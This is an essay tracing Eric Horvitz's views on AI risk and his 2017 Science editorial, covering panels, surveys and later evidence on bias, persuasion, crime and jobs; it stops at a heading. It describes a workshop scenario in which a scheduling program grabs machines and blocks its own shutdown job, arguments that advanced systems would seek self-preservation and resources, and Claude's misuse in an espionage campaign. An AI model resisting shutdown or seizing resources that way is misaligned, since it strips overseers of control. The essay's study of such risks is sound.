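# Eric Horvitz's 2017 Science editorial "AI, people, and society" and his views on AI risk before and after it

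## What Horvitz said about AI risk from 2008 to 2016

Eric Horvitz's *AI, people, and society* is a one-page editorial on how artificial intelligence might affect people and society. *Science* published it on 7 July 2017, when Horvitz was head of Microsoft's research laboratories. He wrote that some people fear losing control of very intelligent machines, but did not say whether he shared that fear. His own opinion has to come from other documents. There are many of these, because he had been organizing studies, writing and giving interviews on the question since 2008.

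Horvitz holds a medical degree and a doctorate from Stanford. His 1990 dissertation, *Computation and Action Under Bounded Resources*, dealt with how a reasoner should act when it lacks the time or computing power to find the best answer. Microsoft, where he is now Chief Scientific Officer, credits him with advances in decision-making under uncertainty. This work involves programs that weigh probabilities against costs, for example by estimating how likely a hospital patient is to return within a month and whether extra care now is worth the money. He joined the company for "six months, maximum", according to a podcast page from Microsoft Research (2017), and was still there 25 years later. From 2007 to 2009 he was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society.

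Superintelligence means a machine intelligence far more capable than people. The best-known account of how one might arise is the intelligence explosion, which the mathematician I. J. Good described in 1965. In a passage that the computer scientist Stuart Russell quotes in his slides, Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine "could design even better machines" and that human intelligence would then fall far behind. Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. People often discuss these ideas together, but they are separable. A quite stupid program could escape control if it ran something dangerous and nobody was watching, and a superintelligence might arise slowly, without an explosion. By 2015, Horvitz was arguing against the idea of an intelligence explosion while urging research on loss of control.

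### The 2009 panel

As AAAI president, Horvitz commissioned a Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures in 2008 and chaired it with Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell. AAAI's online membership list has 25 names, counting both chairs, and includes Andrew Ng, Sebastian Thrun, Tom Mitchell, Barbara Grosz and Peter Stone. The panel's task was to consider the prospect that computers would match or surpass human abilities, respond to concerns about the loss of human control, and think about policies that might constrain what autonomous systems do.

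The members talked by email and phone for several months, and nineteen of them then met at Asilomar, on the California coast, on 21 and 22 February 2009. The chairs wanted the meeting to recall the one molecular biologists had held there in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. But in their interim report that August, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) said the comparison was limited. The biologists had met in a hurry, during a moratorium on their own experiments, whereas AI had shown "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", and its scientists were more inclined to complain that progress was slow.

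David McAllester chaired the subgroup on "Pace, Concerns, Control", which considered long-term fears about AI. The panel's chairs reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity" (the point at which smarter-than-human machines bring the human era to an end) and large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems. The subgroup suggested outreach to explain to people outside the field how unlikely the radical outcomes were, and to direct attention to shorter-term problems that people could act on. Panelists also agreed that more research would be valuable on "understanding and verifying the range of behaviors of complex computational systems". Verifying a program's behavior means proving that it will stay within a set of permitted behaviors, or checking that it does so as it runs.

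The weakness of the interim report is that Horvitz and Selman gave the panel's verdict without its reasons. They gave no probability, no time scale, and no argument for why an intelligence explosion would not happen. The subgroup wanted scientists to share "the rationale for the overall comfort" they felt, but the chairs did not explain it. Some panelists also wanted technical work to define "intelligence explosion" better and to find out how likely its different versions were. It seems odd to recommend reassuring the public about the likelihood of an intelligence explosion while also recommending the research that would establish that likelihood.

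The other two subgroups discussed less speculative problems. Milind Tambe's group, on nearer-term challenges, discussed privacy, the handover of control between people and machines, and systems that can explain their reasoning. It also considered whether criminals or hostile governments might build malware that could learn about its victims over long periods and then act in secret. The chairs knew of no such attack, but the panel wanted research on defenses before one occurred. David Waltz's group, on ethical and legal questions, asked who is liable when an autonomous system makes a costly mistake that nobody foresaw, and how dealing with machines that appear to care about people, but do not, affects those people.

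Horvitz and Selman signed the interim report as chairs, so the skepticism in it belongs to the group. The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009) quotes Horvitz himself that summer. He said that "sooner or later" the society would have had to make some sort of statement, because so many people were now worried about intelligent machines. In explaining the worry, he said that "technologists are replacing religion" and likened the pull of their ideas to that of the Rapture, the Christian belief that God will lift the faithful up to heaven. He gave no estimate of his own. At least one participant left the meeting more concerned, though not about superintelligence: Tom Mitchell of Carnegie Mellon said he had gone in very optimistic and come out wanting to speak up, in particular about the vast quantity of data on people's personal lives.

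Published criticism came when Horvitz and Selman's *Interim Report from the Panel Chairs* (2012) was reprinted in a book of essays on the singularity, followed by two comments. The one by Vernor Vinge, the computer scientist and novelist who had popularized the idea of the singularity, was surprisingly friendly. Vinge agreed that explicit AI research is one part of a much larger human undertaking, and that better software and hardware for collaboration matter. He thought collaboration and continued conversation were the most important measures for a good outcome. He did not dispute the panel's skepticism, and he added that "no one need cry in the wilderness" about the singularity, since more and more people would join the effort, mostly for happy reasons.

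Itamar Arel criticized the interim report more sharply. He thought it reflected the field's disappointment at the lack of a breakthrough, and that a breakthrough might well come in the not so distant future. He wrote that dismissing the scenarios could turn out to be "a historical mistake of epic proportions". He mentioned "deep machine learning", then still a niche, as an example of promising work.

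Selman later described something close to what Arel had expected. In his undated slides, *Intelligence Explosion*, he recalled that the panel had seen a need for careful study but "no high urgency for immediate action", and that its members had found the warnings from outside the field too alarmist. Five years later, he wrote, a good fraction of AI researchers had changed their minds. The main reason he gave was that machine perception had started to work. Researchers had spent decades developing planning and reasoning methods that assumed some other system would supply perceptual input, and such systems now existed. They used deep neural networks, whose core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but which had needed several orders of magnitude more data and computing power. Selman noted that the field had not predicted their success, which casts some doubt on the panel's judgment, since its members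 had relied partly on the pace of progress they were used to. He also made clear that researchers still did not agree on what to do.

### The 2014 memo and the remark of January 2015

Early in 2014, Horvitz proposed a century-long study of AI to Stanford, with a new panel of experts reporting every five years. The university accepted, Horvitz and his wife funded it, and it became the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100). His framing memo, *One-Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014), proposed eighteen topics, from privacy and warfare to the philosophy of mind. One topic was "Loss of control of AI systems". Horvitz asked whether such a loss of control is possible, how it might happen, and what people could do beforehand to make it less likely. "Anxieties need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted", he wrote. He thought studies could either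 calm people by showing that the feared outcomes were infeasible or guide efforts to prevent them.

That formally leaves the question open, but the rest of the memo gives more weight to AI's benefits than to fears about it. Horvitz expected the harm from delays in adopting useful AI, in hospitals for example, to keep outweighing the concerns that some had voiced. He asked whether anxiety about losing control, which "some consider premature or erroneous", might slow or even shut down research that would help people. He listed the origin of fears about superintelligence as a subject for psychological study. In his account of the 2009 panel, he mentioned its optimism about the value of AI but left out its skepticism about an intelligence explosion.

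Within a year, newspapers were covering the subject. Elon Musk told students in October 2014 that with AI "we are summoning the demon", and in December Stephen Hawking told the BBC that AI could end the human race. Horvitz responded in January 2015, in a video marking his receipt of the Feigenbaum Prize, an AAAI award for AI research. According to the BBC's *Out of control AI will not kill us, believes Microsoft Research chief*, he said there had been concerns about the long-term prospect of losing control of certain kinds of intelligences, and added, "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen."

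This is the plainest statement of his own view in the period. His reason was that people would be "very proactive in terms of how we field AI systems", and he did not call loss of control impossible. His forecast therefore depends on how careful companies and governments are. Horvitz also described AI as the "next if not last enduring competitive battlefield" among the big technology firms, including his employer, and such competition gives firms a reason to hurry. The worry he did admit to was privacy, since machines could draw deep inferences about people by combining scraps of harmless data.

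In the same month he signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. The letter called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". His signature is weak evidence that he was alarmed. ITPro's *Microsoft research chief hits back at AI doom & gloom* noted that Hawking and Musk had also signed the letter, so people could accept it whether or not they expected catastrophe.

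### The 2015 article with Thomas Dietterich

Horvitz made his fullest argument of these years with Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University, who had sat on the 2009 panel and was now AAAI president himself. The earlier of its two versions, *Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Dietterich and Horvitz, 2015), came out in January, and the press quoted its statement that doomsday scenarios were "more in the realm of science fiction than science fact". Readers of the forum LessWrong, where many people take the risk from superintelligence seriously, argued about it in a thread now titled *(misleading title removed)*. The person who started the thread complained that the two men never engaged with the idea that superintelligence makes control a qualitatively harder problem. Another reader objected that the quotation stopped in the middle of a paragraph and gave a false impression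 of the essay.

In October, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) published the revised version, *Rise of Concerns about AI*, in *Communications of the ACM* without the science-fiction sentence. They argued against an intelligence explosion using computational complexity, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A runaway process of self-improvement, they wrote, "runs counter to our current understandings" of the limits that complexity places on learning and reasoning.

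They did not spell out the steps, but the idea is familiar. For many planning and reasoning problems, the best known methods take exponentially more work as the problem grows. Suppose a plan with n interacting choices takes 2ⁿ steps to work out. A machine that can perform 2⁴⁰ steps handles 40 choices, and one a thousand times faster handles about 50. An intelligence explosion requires each improvement to make the next one easier to find, but here each added choice doubles the work. Michael Littman of Brown University made a similar argument that January. According to Polhemus (2015), in *Michael Littman Refutes "Doomsday" AI Fears In Live Science*, he tested the idea of runaway intelligence against Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, and against NP-completeness, a property of many hard problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

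This is a real obstacle to the simplest picture of an explosion, in which intelligence keeps increasing itself without difficulty, but it is not much of an obstacle to other versions. Results about complexity mostly concern exact answers to the worst cases, whereas working AI systems produce good but inexact answers to ordinary ones, which was the subject of Horvitz's dissertation. Even if complexity does limit intelligence, the limit could be far above human level. Dietterich and Horvitz conceded that nobody had explored the possibility deeply in formal work, and they cautioned that self-design and optimization "might still lead to significant jumps in competencies". It is hard to tell how much of the reasoning is Horvitz's, since Dietterich (2015) also rejected the comparison with a nuclear chain reaction in his own essay, *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*.

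They then described a danger that does not require superintelligence. Without careful oversight and failsafe mechanisms, an autonomous system that "would not need to be particularly intelligent" could do great harm if someone gave it access to machines that synthesize biologically active molecules, to a large part of the financial markets, or to major weapons.

Most of the article is about nearer risks, which Dietterich and Horvitz sorted into five classes:

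- Bugs. Engineers test autopilot and spacecraft software with great care, and AI software needs the same, with the added difficulty that a learned system may meet situations nobody foresaw. One remedy is a second process that watches the system and steps in when it departs from its designers' intentions.
- Cybersecurity. An attacker could change what a system does by tampering with its training data or with the preferences its designers have encoded.
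- The "Sorcerer's Apprentice". A passenger tells a self-driving car to get to the airport as quickly as possible, and it drives at 125 mph. Systems have to work out what people intend, and know when to stop and ask.
- Shared autonomy. Pilots who take over suddenly from an autopilot may not understand the state of the aircraft, and accidents have followed.
- Socioeconomic impacts. Dietterich and Horvitz thought automation at least partly responsible for the growing gap between GDP per head and median wages.

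The article connects near-term and distant risks by describing many stories of out-of-control superintelligence as variations on the "Sorcerer's Apprentice" problem. That makes the distant problem look like a known engineering problem on a larger scale, which is more or less what the LessWrong critic had objected to. When a car misreads an instruction, its driver can brake, but the article doesn't separately address the harder case of a system that can prevent people from correcting it.

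Dietterich and Horvitz still wrote that computer scientists must keep investigating loss of control "via any pathway", even if they judge the danger "very small and far in the future". They wanted deeper study of how superintelligence or anything else could lead to "even temporary losses of control", and safety practices to follow if the risk proved significant. They considered the near-term risks more important.

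### The first AI100 report and the Senate hearing of 2016

The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) published its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030*, in September 2016. A panel of seventeen led by Peter Stone found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". The panel wrote that nobody had built a machine with long-term goals and intent of its own, that nobody was likely to in the near future, and that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible". It also warned that public fear could slow AI development or drive it underground, which would hinder work on making AI safe.

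The conclusions are not Horvitz's, because he was not one of the seventeen panel members. He sat on the seven-member Standing Committee that set the panel's charge and recruited Stone. The conclusions also don't independently confirm those of the 2009 panel, because Stone, four others on his panel and four of the seven committee members had served on that earlier panel. The claim about what is "probably" impossible also goes well beyond the subject of Stone's panel, which was life in a typical North American city up to 2030.

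On 30 November 2016, Horvitz testified for Microsoft before a Senate subcommittee chaired by Ted Cruz of Texas. Cruz's office called it the first congressional hearing on AI alone (*Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*). The second half of Horvitz's written statement, *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2016), lists challenges, starting with jobs, which he discussed at greatest length. He saw an "urgent need" to train and retrain American workers, and warned that the income gap would widen without it. He also discussed judges who use predictive models in bail decisions, where biased data could lead to unfair outcomes, and driving systems that may have to trade the safety of passengers against that of pedestrians. He thought it feasible to build systems that influence people's beliefs without their noticing, and asked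 for more work on detecting such systems. The other challenges on his list were privacy and cyberattacks.

Horvitz gave one sentence, under "Safety and robustness in the open world", to the long-term fear that smart systems might modify themselves and "shift their own operating parameters and machinery". He did not say whose fear it was. He treated the problem as a direction for research, alongside malicious attacks and situations that a system's designers never considered. He proposed verification, failsafe design, and control theory, which can guarantee safe operation up to a stated probability of failure as long as the assumptions about the world hold. His six recommendations to the senators concerned research money, public data, ethical guidelines, privacy and training, and none dealt with loss of control.

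The senators raised it themselves. Cruz asked when Skynet, the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, would go online, and whether Musk was right about the demon. Horvitz replied that there was a lot of hype about general AI and that people needed to "reflect and review what's possible", according to The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016). He added that it is useful to imagine bad outcomes in order to thwart them, according to the Computing Research Association's *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"* (2016). Route Fifty (2016) reported him as saying that nothing like Skynet was anywhere near possible with current technology, but that how to stop systems from changing their own programming was a question to work on now.

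## The July 2017 editorial and what it argues

### Two meetings in early 2017

In the seven months between the Senate hearing and the editorial, Horvitz helped organize two meetings at which AI researchers openly discussed catastrophe. The Future of Life Institute held the first, Beneficial AI 2017, at Asilomar in January. Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, lists him as one of seven members of a scientific organizing committee, along with Bart Selman and Stuart Russell. The 2009 panel had met in the same place and doubted that an intelligence explosion would happen. At the 2017 meeting, one panel debated whether self-improving AI would bring a "fast takeoff, slow takeoff or no takeoff", and the speakers at a session called "Superintelligence: Science or fiction?" included Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. It is unclear whether Horvitz attended. The published program shows no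 talk or panel by him, and Conn does not name him among the people in the group photograph or those missing from it.

He had a larger part in the second meeting, a workshop called "Envisioning and Addressing Adverse AI Outcomes" at Arizona State University from 24 to 26 February. He organized it with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds research on AI risk, and Lawrence Krauss, the physicist who directed the university's Origins Project. Musk and Tallinn funded the workshop, according to a Bloomberg report that TechCentral republished. About 40 scientists, cybersecurity experts and policy specialists took part. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge sent two staff members and noted that researchers from three similar organizations also came.

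As homework, participants had to submit a realistic worst-case scenario set five to 25 years in the future. The organizers grouped the entries into six areas and assigned each a red team of attackers and a blue team of defenders. All three organizers signed the letter of instructions, *Adverse Outcomes & Teams for Origins Project Scientific Workshop* (Krauss, 2017). They asked the red teams how to make each outcome more damaging, longer or harder to stop. They asked the blue teams how to prevent it or reduce the damage, and what early warnings to look for.

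The workshop's booklet, the ASU Origins Project's *Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2017), lists the six areas as market manipulation, propaganda and forged identities, war, cyberattacks, AI systems that seize resources, and a gradual loss of human agency. Horvitz sat on the red teams for propaganda and war and contributed to the background texts for both. The text on war describes two trends that together could start a large war, either by mistake or because a third party wanted one. Military competition pushes slow human judgment out of decisions about when to respond, and AI makes it easier to forge a convincing signal of an enemy's intentions.

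The resource scenario, to which Horvitz is not a named contributor, comes closest to loss of control. A technology company uses a learning program to assign computing jobs to machines in its data centers, with the goal of finishing them quickly. The program's own learning also runs as a job. After an engineer changes a setting, the program can get more machines for itself, and it starts creating more and more copies of that job at very high priority. The engineers notice and submit a job that would shut the program down. But the program controls which jobs run and never assigns that one to a machine, so staff have to switch off every server by hand.

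This story doesn't depend on superintelligence or malice. It also involves a system that can prevent people from correcting it, a case that Horvitz's 2015 article with Thomas Dietterich had not treated separately.

Kathleen Fisher of Tufts University led the session on automated cyberattacks, in which the defenders did badly. The defenders argued that an advanced AI attack would need so much computing power and communication that someone would detect it. The attackers replied that they could hide the activity behind something harmless, such as an addictive video game. Horvitz gave a more modest example, research showing how to make a self-driving car misread a stop sign as a yield sign. He told Bloomberg that AI had "rough edges and potential downsides, like any technology", and that people had to think through the possible outcomes in more detail than before. Krauss recalled that some of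 the project's more pessimistic backers had found Horvitz too positive when planning began about two years earlier.

The workshop was closed to the public, but ASU News' *Will we control artificial intelligence or will it control us?* advertised a public debate, "Who's in Control?", between the three organizers on the Saturday evening.

### The text

*Science* ran the editorial in "The cyberscientist", a special issue on AI as a research tool. Appenzeller (2017) introduced the issue in *The scientists’ apprentice*, writing enthusiastically about systems that learn to find patterns in data too large and messy for people to handle. Horvitz had one page, about 600 words, to discuss what else AI might do.

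Horvitz began with Isaac Asimov, who had observed in an essay that writers often showed robots destroying their creators. Asimov rejected this picture and made up his "laws of robotics" to keep fictional robots safe and benevolent. Horvitz then moved quickly from the 1955 proposal that introduced the phrase "artificial intelligence" to deep learning, which had brought "surprising jumps" in the accuracy of pattern recognition. Consumers could now buy speech-to-speech translation and partly self-driving cars. But he wrote that many hard problems remained, and that many abilities of the human mind still mystified AI scientists.

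He then turned to the concerns. Some people, he wrote, fear that superintelligences will arise and that humans will lose control of AI, a fear "echoing themes from age-old stories". Other people had concentrated on nearer-term issues. He explained only one of these: classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, guide high-stakes decisions in health care and criminal justice, and biases buried in their data may make the results unfair and inaccurate. The rest of the list is very compressed:

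- legal and ethical questions about decisions that autonomous systems make
- the difficulty of explaining a system's inferences
- new forms of surveillance that threaten civil liberties
- "precision manipulation aimed at persuasion"
- criminal uses of AI
- destabilizing effects in military applications
- the loss of jobs and wider inequalities in wealth.

Horvitz proposed focused studies, monitoring and analysis of AI's effects in general, with social scientists, psychologists, economists and lawyers working alongside computer scientists. On longer-term issues, he wanted conversations "to bridge differences of opinion about the possibilities of superintelligence and malevolent AI". He also suggested "working to specify trajectories and outcomes" and bringing in experts on software verification, security and failsafe design.

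The phrase about trajectories is vague, but the booklet from the February workshop suggests what he probably meant. It contains a "sample trajectory" for propaganda and a "possible trajectory" for the runaway scheduler, each a numbered or bulleted series of small, plausible steps towards a bad outcome. Writing down the steps turns a general fear into claims that an engineer can check. It also shows how the three kinds of expertise could help. In the scheduler's case, verification could establish that the program always carries out a shutdown order, security could stop it from getting around the limits on the machines it may use, and failsafe design could put the off switch somewhere the program cannot control.

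These are more specific than anything Horvitz proposed for the imminent harms. He called for research on biased classifiers and lost jobs but did not name a method or a remedy.

He then gave "the good news" that people had organized studies, programs and projects. He named the 2009 panel, AI100, work at the US National Academies, an April 2017 report on automation and the American workforce, and the Partnership on AI, a new nonprofit in which companies, academics and civil society groups were to recommend best practices for developing and using AI.

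Horvitz ended by returning to Asimov, who had written that if knowledge presented danger, he could not believe that "the solution was ignorance". Asimov thought the solution had to be wisdom, and that people learned to handle danger safely. Horvitz agreed, and called for "intellectual curiosity, care, and collaboration". The quotation works against people who dismiss the dangers, since they refuse to look at them, and against people who would stop the research, since they choose ignorance. It is less useful against someone who wants the research to continue more slowly or under rules, which is not a call for ignorance.

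### "Imminent" harms and what "some fear"

Horvitz first attributed both sets of concerns to other people, writing that "some" fear superintelligence and "others" focus on nearer-term issues. He then described the nearer-term issues in his own voice and, by the end of the list, called them "imminent concerns". He continued to attribute the fear of superintelligence to unnamed people, and added only that it resembles old stories. The comparison makes the fear sound less like a technical judgment, but it doesn't show that the fear is mistaken, since people have also told stories about real dangers such as plagues and floods.

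The contrast also combines several questions. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argued that people use "near-term" and "long-term" to cover four things: how advanced the AI is, when its effects are felt, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. In Horvitz's paragraph, "imminent" is about time, "superintelligences" is about capability, and "some fear" suggests doubt. The runaway scheduler fits neither of his groups, because it is a loss of control with fairly ordinary technology. Surveillance could begin at once and still have consequences that last for generations. Even the workshop's text on propaganda, to which he had contributed, moved from personalized advertising to the possibility that AI systems would one day "persuade, subjugate, and control populations" on their own.

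Knowing that a danger is distant also does not settle whether to work on it now. Prunkl and Whittlestone cited Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who used survey data in 2016 to argue that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's case for concern had never assumed it would come soon. Horvitz avoided Etzioni's mistake by asking for work on both short-term and long-term effects.

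"Malevolent AI" is a worse choice of words. The workshop booklet had set out the more usual argument, that a system's goal can be unrelated to how capable it is, and that for a great many goals, a sufficiently advanced system would find it useful to preserve itself and gain resources. Such a system could do enormous harm without wishing anyone ill. A reader who knew only the editorial might think the disagreement was about whether machines could turn evil. Horvitz may have meant AI built by malevolent people, but he did not say so, and verification and failsafe design are mainly remedies for systems that go wrong without ill will.

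The differences of opinion Horvitz wanted to bridge extended to his own company, Microsoft. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, divided AI experts into "presentists" and "futurists". He used Kate Crawford, a principal researcher at Microsoft, to represent the presentists. She had written in 2016 that "hand-wringing" about an existential threat was a distraction from discrimination and inequality. Horvitz listed such harms first but did not call the fear of an existential threat a distraction. Baum did not discuss the editorial, but he also wanted the two sides to cooperate. He recommended encouraging AI researchers to care about effects on society, doing technical research that would help with both present and future systems, and using government policy, which Horvitz's editorial does not mention.

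### What AI researchers thought at the time

The best evidence from the time on how many people "some" referred to is a survey reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). The survey went to 1,634 researchers who had published at the two main machine learning conferences of 2015, and 352 (21%) replied. They answered in May and June 2016, and the results came out in May 2017, shortly before the editorial.

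On average, the respondents gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers within 45 years. The median probability they gave to an "extremely bad" long-run outcome from such machines, with human extinction as the example, was 5%, which is much more than most people would accept for a disaster of that size. Forty-eight percent wanted society to give research on reducing AI's risks a higher priority, and 12% wanted a lower one.

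The same researchers were asked about an intelligence explosion, and half of those who answered thought the argument for it was probably wrong, while 29% thought it was probably right. Grace and colleagues also showed some respondents an argument by Stuart Russell for why highly advanced AI might be dangerous. Seventy percent said the problem he raised was at least moderately important, but 63% thought working on it was currently less valuable than working on other problems in the field. Horvitz and Dietterich had taken a similar position in 2015, when they argued that the danger deserved research but that nearer problems mattered more.

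The 50% estimate rose from 45 years to 122 when Grace and colleagues asked instead when machines would be able to do every occupation, which sounds like nearly the same question. The respondents probably did not have firm estimates. Still, opinion changed little over the next few years. Horowitz (2022), in *Forecasting AI Progress*, reported a survey from late 2019 in which researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060.

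### What Horvitz left out

Horvitz gave no probability that people would lose control of AI and no date for superintelligence, and he did not say whether he thought either was likely. He also did not mention regulation, licensing or limits on research, although he had been discussing regulation four months earlier. In their letter to the workshop's participants, he and his fellow organizers had listed "regulatory activities and treaties" among the possible remedies, and CSER left the workshop seeing scope for new regulation of automated finance and health care. The nearest equivalent in the editorial is the Partnership on AI, which could only make recommendations, so readers of *Science* learned of no measure that would oblige a company to do anything. The editorial was only six hundred words long, so the omission does not show that he opposed regulation.

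Horvitz said little about his part in the encouraging work he described. The 2009 panel was his project, and according to *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and its Impact* (2018), its findings and the reactions to it led him to design AI100. Microsoft's description of the podcast *Potential and Pitfalls of AI with Dr. Eric Horvitz* (2020) credits him with co-founding the Partnership on AI, and the biographical note in *Now, Later, and Lasting* (Horvitz, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) calls him its chair emeritus. The author's note in *Science* mentions his AAAI presidency and his role in founding AI100, but not his connection with the Partnership. Much of the evidence he gave that people were dealing with the problem was therefore work he had helped to start. The editorial does not mention the January conference or the February workshop, both of which received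 money from Musk and Tallinn.

The tone is clearly less reassuring than in 2009. Horvitz dropped the panel's advice to reassure the public, which he and Selman had passed on, and instead wanted conversations between people who disagreed. He mentioned the panel but not its skepticism, and the first AI100 report but not its finding that AI was no imminent threat to humankind. He also left out the suggestion in Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) that the danger of losing control might be small and distant.

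This may reveal little about how likely Horvitz thought a loss of control was. Someone who put the chance at one in a thousand or at one in ten could have written the editorial. It invited people to bridge their differences, and such an invitation works better if the person making it doesn't take a side. Horvitz also directed research at a company that sold AI, which gave him reasons both to avoid sounding alarmed and to seem responsible. He may even have chosen the phrase "some fear" to suit the occasion. The undated abstract of a talk he gave at Data & Society, a research institute, simply lists "runaway AI" among the concerns, next to biased data and attacks on AI systems.

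Other evidence from the period is a better guide to his private opinion. Bloomberg described him as optimistic in March 2017, and he is not known to have withdrawn, in those months, his January 2015 statement that he did not think people would lose control. He probably still thought so, but by July 2017 he believed the possibility deserved more effort. He had spent a weekend helping experts work out in detail how things could go wrong, and he now recommended that kind of work to the readers of *Science*.

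No one seems to have published a reply to the editorial. The Computing Community Consortium, on whose council Horvitz had served, reposted the editorial three days after it appeared and added only a paragraph about its own work on AI. The Living Library website reposted it without comment.

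## How the editorial's concerns have turned out

Horvitz gave no dates or sizes for the harms in the 2017 editorial, so later events can only show whether he identified real harms and emphasized the right ones. The first test is easy to pass, because when so many people use a technology, almost any possible harm will happen to someone. The second is harder, and Horvitz took a position on it by calling the nearer harms "imminent" and attributing the fear of superintelligence to other people.

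### Bias in health care

Horvitz explained only one harm, bias in classifiers. Two years later, *Science* published what became the best-known example. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial program that gave patients risk scores, which American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. They compared the records of about 6,000 Black patients and about 43,500 white patients at one large hospital, and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the score that led to automatic enrollment, Black patients had about a quarter more chronic illnesses.

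The program predicted how much a patient's care would cost, as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed, and did not use race. Black patients had less access to care, so their care cost less at the same level of illness, and the program scored them as healthier than they were. Correcting this would have raised the Black share of patients who got extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. Horvitz had described this kind of bias accurately, but "imminent" understated it. The hospital's records dated from 2013 to 2015, so the harm was already happening when he wrote.

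Language models show a similar problem. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models*, Omar, Soffer and colleagues (2025) gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, half of them real and half invented. They kept the medical facts the same while varying the description of the patient, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. The models recommended CT and MRI scans more often for patients described as having high incomes. For some gay and transgender groups, they recommended mental health assessments six or seven times as often as the medical facts justified. Nobody treated a patient on the basis of these answers, so the study doesn't show that the bias harmed anyone. But it may be harder to correct than the hospital program's bias, which Obermeyer and colleagues could trace to one badly chosen target, because a language model has no single target of that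 kind to replace.

### Persuasion

One of Horvitz's concerns was "precision manipulation aimed at persuasion". *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test of something like it. Nearly 77,000 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The model was told to argue for a position, and participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100.

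The models changed people's minds. Extra training for persuasion increased the effect by up to 51%, and better instructions by up to 27%. The most successful instruction was to fill the conversation with facts and evidence. Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than one point on the scale. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

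Horvitz was therefore right about persuasion, but so far "precision" seems to have been the wrong thing to worry about. This is not very comforting, because privacy law could limit persuasion that depended on personal data, but a model that can persuade almost anyone with many dubious facts doesn't need that data. On the other hand, Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part in the conversation, and a voter at home can close the window. Changing someone's mind with true facts is not manipulation either, so the word fits here only because of the loss of accuracy.

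### Criminal use

In August 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organizations, including health care providers and emergency services, and to demand ransoms. In November, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described a larger operation. A group that Anthropic believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty companies and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions.

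The November case was espionage, which is not quite what Horvitz meant by "criminal uses", but the same abilities can be used for crime. Claude sometimes reported login details that did not work or presented public information as secret, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic is the only source for this account, and some security researchers complained that it contained no technical indicators they could use to verify it.

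The defenders at the February 2017 workshop had expected someone to notice an advanced AI attack. Anthropic noticed one in 2025, but only because the attackers were using its service. If they had run a freely available model on their own machines, no such company would have been monitoring them. The third AI100 panel, which reported in November 2026, treated cybersecurity as a general problem. *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream* (Smith, 2026) lists it among the twelve main findings, as a major area of abuse and one where powerful systems might themselves cause harm.

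### Jobs

The best evidence that AI is affecting employment concerns young people. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used ADP payroll records covering millions of American workers up to June 2026. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations where AI can do much of the work was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with that of their peers in occupations where AI can do little. The figure was 13% in the first version of the paper, a year earlier. The researchers found no comparable gap among experienced workers and no evidence of widespread job losses.

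The 19% is the gap between two groups, not the share of jobs that disappeared, and it would also widen if the less exposed occupations grew. Critics challenged the first version immediately, as Lichtenberg (2026) recounted in *Fortune*. One alternative explanation is that interest rates rose in 2022 and technology companies stopped hiring after years of overhiring, which fits the dates about as well as the release of ChatGPT does. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to address this by comparing workers within the same firm, since a firm's financial troubles should affect both exposed and unexposed staff. Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, noted that other researchers had found similar effects on the hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the United States and Britain.

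In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and matched their answers to official records of pay and hours. They found that chatbots had no measurable effect on either, and they could rule out average changes of more than a percent or two.

Both results could be correct. Humlum and Vestergaard followed people who already had jobs, and a firm can stop hiring beginners without changing the pay or hours of its current staff. Their records also end in 2024, before AI agents were in wide use. Horvitz wrote that AI might "displace workers from jobs", but the pattern Brynjolfsson and colleagues found looks more like young people not getting the jobs in the first place.

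### The rest of the list

The other items have all come up in practice:

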